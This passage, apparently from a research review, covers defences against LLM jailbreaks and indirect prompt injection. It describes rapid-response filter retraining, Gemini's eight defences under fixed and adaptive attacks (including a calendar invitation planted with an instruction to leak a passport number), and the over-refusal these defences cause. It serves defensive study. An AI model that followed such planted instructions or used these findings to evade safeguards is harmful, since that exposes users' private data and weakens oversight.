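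All five methods were given the same observed examples and tested on the same attacks, so the amount of transfer depends on the kind of defence as well as on how similar the attacks are. A transfer matrix for a set of attacks is therefore specific to a particular defence. In Wu and colleagues' game, the defender divides a budget under one given matrix. A real defender can also choose the method, and may gain more by switching from text patterns to a fine-tuned filter than by dividing effort better among attacks.

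### What the generated examples contributed

Without any generated jailbreaks, attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded 12% of the time on average over both tests. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. The attack success rate roughly halved for the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly improved for the defensive suffix. The suffix started out better than the fine-tuned filter and the text patterns but ended up worse than the fine-tuned filter.

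Peng and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant by repeating examples when they had fewer generated ones, so the improvement must come from variety, not from more training steps. The quality of the generating model mattered less. Going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though not steadily, and helped the other methods little.

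All five methods increased refusals of ordinary WildChat questions, though the fine-tuned filter did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable, but note that the filter's increase may be small partly because it was trained on WildChat questions.

The generated examples may also have taught the filter to block some harmless requests. Peng and colleagues describe a case where the generating model was supposed to ask for dangerous instructions in the style of Skeleton Key. It wrote the jailbreak text but asked how to make a warning signal for emergencies. The filter's training set seems to include nearly all the generated attempts, each labelled as a jailbreak. Such an example teaches the filter to block the jailbreak text whatever the request. This would help the filter catch variants of the attack, but the wrongly blocked requests would hardly show up in a test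 with WildChat questions.

### Jailbreaks that change over time

Peng and colleagues chose their variants themselves. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) instead studied how jailbreaks changed among real users. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared them and voted on them, and the researchers sampled the more popular ones more often.

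A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its miss rate rose about 27-fold, but the share of jailbreaks it caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%, a ratio of 0.95. As with the fine-tuned filter of Peng and colleagues, a high ratio can hide a large increase in the attacks that get through.

Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new requests, added these to its training data and retrained it. This reduced the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with the detector flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. No one had to label requests after the first month, and having people label all past requests every week worked no better.

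The method relies on the detector recognising jailbreaks similar to those it was trained on. If this week's detector recognises most of next week's slightly altered jailbreaks, it can train on them and get better at recognising later alterations. Over many weeks, it can learn to recognise jailbreaks very different from the ones it started with. A completely new attack interrupts this process, because the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

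Piet and colleagues therefore added a second system that looks for new attacks by their effects. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question in a request, combines the jailbreak with other harmful questions and checks whether a chatbot answers them. When both systems flagged 1% of harmless requests, the second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the self-updating detector missed 0.2%. But the second system was better at finding unfamiliar kinds of attack, such as GCG. They suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically, because it raises false alarms.

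All the jailbreaks in the main dataset were reusable, written by people and contained in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Jailbreaks are more likely to change slowly under these conditions than when someone is testing attacks against the latest version of the detector.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its self-updating filter needed more rounds of updating for more complex jailbreaks, which fits a matrix whose diagonal entries differ from attack to attack. It also reports that the filter forgot little of what it had learned, so the retention condition in Majumdar and Chavan's model may hold fairly well for filters of this kind. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that a system of cooperating language models got better at detecting jailbreaks both when it took in outside information about new attacks and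 when it learned from its own results.

### Anthropic's use of rapid updating

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same idea on classifiers meant to stop people from using the company's models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic used about 16,000 prompts from tests organised by Sharma and colleagues, in which people tried to break an earlier version of the classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on the result. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, a coverage of 0.95.

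This test is more realistic than one in which the researchers design the variants, but its result is harder to interpret. The later half of the prompts probably contains repeats of earlier techniques, variants of them and some new ones, and a single figure does not show how well the classifier handles each kind. The prompts also came from people attacking the earlier version of the classifier, who had no chance to adapt to the retrained one.

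The downside was more over-refusal. False positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, and Anthropic thinks more harmless biology in the training data could correct most of this.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but allows weeks to months for those that require a new kind of defence. It estimates that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that works on most questions about such weapons will be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. For example, if a new one appeared every 50 days and each was fixed within five days, one would be available on at most 10% of days.

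Whether such a gap is tolerable depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so losing access after a few days would disrupt the project. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can cause serious harm.

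Some weaknesses have led Anthropic to redesign its filters instead of just retraining them. Anthropic describes its next generation of classifiers as a two-stage system, in which a detector that needs little compute examines the chatbot's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. A redesign takes longer than retraining, but the differences between the five methods suggest that it can change which attacks the defence covers together.

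A more recent update followed a single report. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the government lifted the controls, a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is good evidence that the classifier protects against the reported technique, but the announcement gives no evidence that it protects against variants.

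Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of such jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends partly on how many tasks a technique works for, and Anthropic may raise it if a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that no fix is available in the near term. In such cases, even quick reporting and fast training would not be enough.

### A production filter that trains on harmless disguises

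*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the filter of the Chinese company Sangfor since April 2026. For each new jailbreak technique, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. A language model works out rewriting rules from these and applies the rules to plain requests covering ten kinds of harm. Peng and colleagues needed only one example per strategy, but they worked with a fixed benchmark rather than a commercial product.

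The system also rewrites harmless requests in the same way. Each update uses about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, and some of the harmless ones are designed to resemble harmful requests. The filter therefore cannot succeed just by blocking the new disguise. The examples generated by Peng and colleagues lack this safeguard.

Before training, the system tests the current filter on the new examples. An unfamiliar attack often makes the filter err mostly in one direction, either blocking too much or letting too much through. The system therefore gives more weight to the examples that correct this error. When Ming and colleagues reversed the weighting, the updated filter did worse.

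The system also looks for new kinds of harm, such as requests for help with gambling, which may not be disguised. It compares each conversation's embedding with the ten nearest in the training data and sets aside conversations that are unusually far from them. If at least 30 of these form a group, staff decide whether the filter needs an update.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The updated filter, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better on six new threats than fixed filters with up to 9 billion. Because it had trained on these threats, the comparison is mainly evidence of self-coverage and of how quickly a small filter can gain it.

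Training a filter on observed attacks also gives attackers some influence over its training data. *Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can use this influence to make the updated filter block harmless requests they choose or miss jailbreaks, even ones that use strategies the filter was trained on.

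## Prompt-injection defences in Gemini under attacks that adapt

Researchers often test a defence with attacks that predate it, but an attacker who can experiment on the defended system has no reason to stick to those. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured how much this matters for Gemini, the language model behind Google's assistant, by testing the same defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

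### A calendar invitation with a planted instruction

In the main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation. Gemini calls a tool that fetches the invitation, which contains an instruction from the attacker. If Gemini follows the instruction, it calls a second tool and copies the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the shared calendar entry. The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so the same instruction has to work on many users.

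An attempt succeeds only if Gemini makes the second call correctly and includes the right number. A program can check this, which avoids most of the judging errors that affect jailbreak tests. Shi and colleagues searched for effective attack texts using one set of invented conversations, measured success on 500 others, and reported the best text from each search. Of their three search methods, Actor-Critic and TAP use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the instruction in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking text to it.

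Without a defence, the most effective attack texts succeeded against Gemini 2.0 between 96.8% and 100% of the time. All these tests used the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products.

### Eight defences, tested twice

Four of the defences change the text that Gemini receives:

- **Examples** describe prompt injection to the model and show how to respond.
- **Spotlighting** inserts special markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them.
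- **Paraphrasing** has another model reword the retrieved text first.
- **A warning** after the retrieved text tells the model not to reveal private information.

The other four try to detect the attack:

- **A perplexity filter** flags text that a language model finds improbable.
- **Self-reflection** asks Gemini itself whether an attack has taken place.
- **A retrieved-data classifier** puts a similar question to a separate model, which gets the retrieved text and Gemini's response.
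- **A user-instruction classifier** gets only the user's request and Gemini's response, and judges whether one plausibly follows from the other.

For the fixed test, Shi and colleagues optimised the attack texts against undefended Gemini 2.0 and then switched the defence on. For the adaptive test, they repeated the optimisation with the defence in place. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the fixed test first and the adaptive test second. When the defence is a detector, an attack counts as successful only if it also escapes detection.

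| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Examples | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Warning | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 |
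| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

Spotlighting lost the most. Its coverage of Actor-Critic attacks was 0.81 in the fixed test and 0.15 in the adaptive one.

In eight of the 24 cases, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal without being any harder to break, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. A real attacker could still use the fixed attack, so the higher of the two success rates is the one that matters. Using the higher rates, an attacker who can choose among the three methods succeeds at least 66% of the time against six of the eight defences, but only 10.8% of the time against the warning and 3.0% against the user-instruction classifier.

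The test setting suits these two defences. Copying a passport number is unrelated to summarising an invitation, so the classifier can easily detect the mismatch. Detection would be harder if the user had asked Gemini to forward some emails and the attacker changed only the address. The classifier may also block harmless actions that look unrelated to the request, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often. The warning has a similar drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information.

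A defence's coverage can also change with the model. In an email version of the task, spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed Actor-Critic attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash from 97.6% to 3%, a coverage of 0.97. Shi and colleagues found that results on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, and recommend retesting every defence on each new version.

### What adversarial fine-tuning gained

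Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial examples. The team used the three search methods to find successful attacks on many tools, then had a language model produce thousands of variations. To get responses for the model to imitate, they ran it with the warning in place and kept only responses that ignored the planted instruction and completed the user's task. They also trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

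This training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table compares adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, in per cent.

| Attack | Email (in training) | Calendar (left out) | Email coverage | Calendar coverage | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
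| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Shi and colleagues summarise these results as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. The average matters little to an attacker who can choose TAP, which still succeeds 94.6% of the time in the calendar task. The protection carried over fully to the new tool against Actor-Critic and Beam Search, but hardly at all against TAP.

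These coverages do not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made attacks in ordinary language more effective, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better. The experiment also does not test the longest distance, to an unfamiliar kind of attack, because all three search methods contributed to the training data.

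The defence looked much better on a fixed test. This test used 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, a coverage of 0.80. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. The fixed test covered more tools than the adaptive test, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the extra tools are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.80 and the adaptive test's 0.05.

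Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar task to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. The additive formula from the 2026 game works well here. The separate coverages, 0.89 for the warning and 0.05 for the move to Gemini 2.5, add up to 0.95, and the combination reached 0.94. Gemini 2.5 had learned from responses produced under such a warning, which may have made it more likely to follow one.

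Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ordinary performance. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between chatbot answers, which put it level with other leading models. The score makes a large general loss unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the most likely side effect, which is that the model ignores instructions in a document even when the user wants it to follow them.

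### Later figures

Google has since added more layers of defence. According to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan incoming content before it reaches the part of Gemini that plans its actions, and the model itself checks for planted instructions. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules outside the model also restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. These rules apply regardless of how an injection is worded, so an attacker who rewrites it must still find a permitted route.

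Other developers now report much lower attack success rates than those for Gemini 2.5. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which suggests that the attacks were prepared in advance rather than developed against each model. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model is 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust against direct injection. These scores probably reflect real progress, but they cannot be compared with Google's adaptive results unless we know how the attackers chose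 their texts.

### Why more training attacks may not help

How well adversarial fine-tuning works depends on the variety of the attacks as well as their number. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, as sources of training data. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each collection with reinforcement learning, then tested it on 40 tasks against three other attacks, two of them adaptive. The most successful attack worked 47.5% of the time after training on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

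The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method. These differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, so the main evidence is the first comparison. The 40 tasks were also ones in which simple attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen model (Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026).

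He and colleagues suspect that both programs reuse a few strategies in new wording. To test this, they compressed each collection into a dictionary of strategies, much as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* did for jailbreaks, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained attacks from another source. If a program keeps discovering useful strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell.

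Their own program, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the dictionary does not explain well. Its score reached about 0.60, and models trained on its attacks resisted more than 99.5% of fixed attacks on average. Adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

Google DeepMind's thousands of variations also came from a small number of original attacks. If the variations rely on the same few strategies, that could help explain why TAP still succeeded, though nobody has tested this.

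### The same skill or a new one

Other studies have found results similar to Google's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and bypassed them with stronger adaptive attacks. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) reached an average attack success rate of 46.2% against a jailbreak defence for which the reported rate had been 0%.

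The 2026 game includes only part of this adaptation. Its best-response attacker can switch to the least covered skill composition, but Wu and colleagues fix the process that turns an intent and a composition into a prompt, so the attacker cannot get better at using the same skills. The adaptive searches against Gemini do make this kind of improvement. There are two ways to enter their result in the transfer matrix.

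Suppose that building a defence takes one unit of effort, and that Actor-Critic rewriting counts as a single skill even when the attack is adjusted to the defence. Spotlighting's self-coverage is then 0.15, because the attacker will use the version that works best, and the 0.81 from the fixed test was an overestimate. The self-coverage condition still holds, but with a much smaller α. It nearly fails for the perplexity filter, which is meant to catch random-looking text. The best Beam Search text succeeded 97.8% of the time with the filter and 98.6% without it, a coverage of 0.01. Image classifiers trained with a one-step attack failed similarly when the attacker took more steps.

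Alternatively, we can treat the adjusted attack as a new skill with its own row and column. Spotlighting then keeps its self-coverage of 0.81, and its transfer ratio to the new skill is 0.15/0.81, or about 0.18. The attacker's success rate is 82.4% under either description, but this one makes the list longer. If attackers can always produce another version, the number of compositions n keeps growing, and the coverage that self-coverage guarantees per unit of effort, α/n, shrinks towards zero.

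Counting every version as a separate skill protects α, but it also breaks the limit on incoming transfer. Suppose an attacker rewords one attack 1,000 times, and a unit of effort on any version gives a coverage of 1 against that version and 0.9 against each of the others. Each version's incoming transfer is then about 900 and rises with every rewording, so no fixed L can hold. Defining a skill more broadly preserves the limit but lowers α. Nobody can check either assumption without first deciding what counts as one skill.

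Grouping attacks by strategy, as He and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise. A reworded attack counts as the same skill, while one that the dictionary cannot explain counts as new. But attacks with the same strategy can differ greatly in strength. Shi and colleagues took a weak attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 and made random changes to its spelling and capitalisation. Within 100 queries, its success rate on separate test prompts rose from 4% to 32%. A single matrix entry for a strategy is therefore useful only if it gives the coverage of the strongest version an attacker can find.

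A defence's protection against related attacks can shrink in the same way as its protection against the attack it was built to stop. If attackers know that a defence stops one attack and partly stops a related one, they can adjust both to get around it. Updating the defence quickly may restore some of the protection, but attackers can then search for a way around the new version. Each entry in the matrix therefore applies to attackers of a particular ability at a particular time, and needs to state the date and how much searching the attackers did.

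### What the attacker has to pay

A defence that attackers can eventually break may still be worth having. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Finding an attack text that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

The Gemini experiments do not show that defences made the search longer. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best text for the undefended calendar task, and between 540 and 3,780 against the eight defences. These numbers count the queries up to the best text, however poor it was, so they do not measure how many queries it takes to reach a given success rate.

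The defences do increase the number of targets an attacker needs. If every user is equally likely to fall for the attack, each success takes about nine targets against the warning and 33 against the user-instruction classifier, compared with one against the undefended model. This increase matters a great deal to an attacker who wants a particular person's data and risks discovery with each failure, but less to one who can send the same text to 100,000 people, because a 3% success rate would still produce 3,000 victims.

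Derya and Sunar measured more directly how much computation the search takes. Against the defence they built to replace JBShield, the best adaptive attack succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, if finding an attack takes 13 times the resources, the product of discovery and repair rates needed to make the attacker give up falls to a thirteenth. So a defence that adaptive attacks can break could still deter attackers, if the defender also finds and repairs the breaks.
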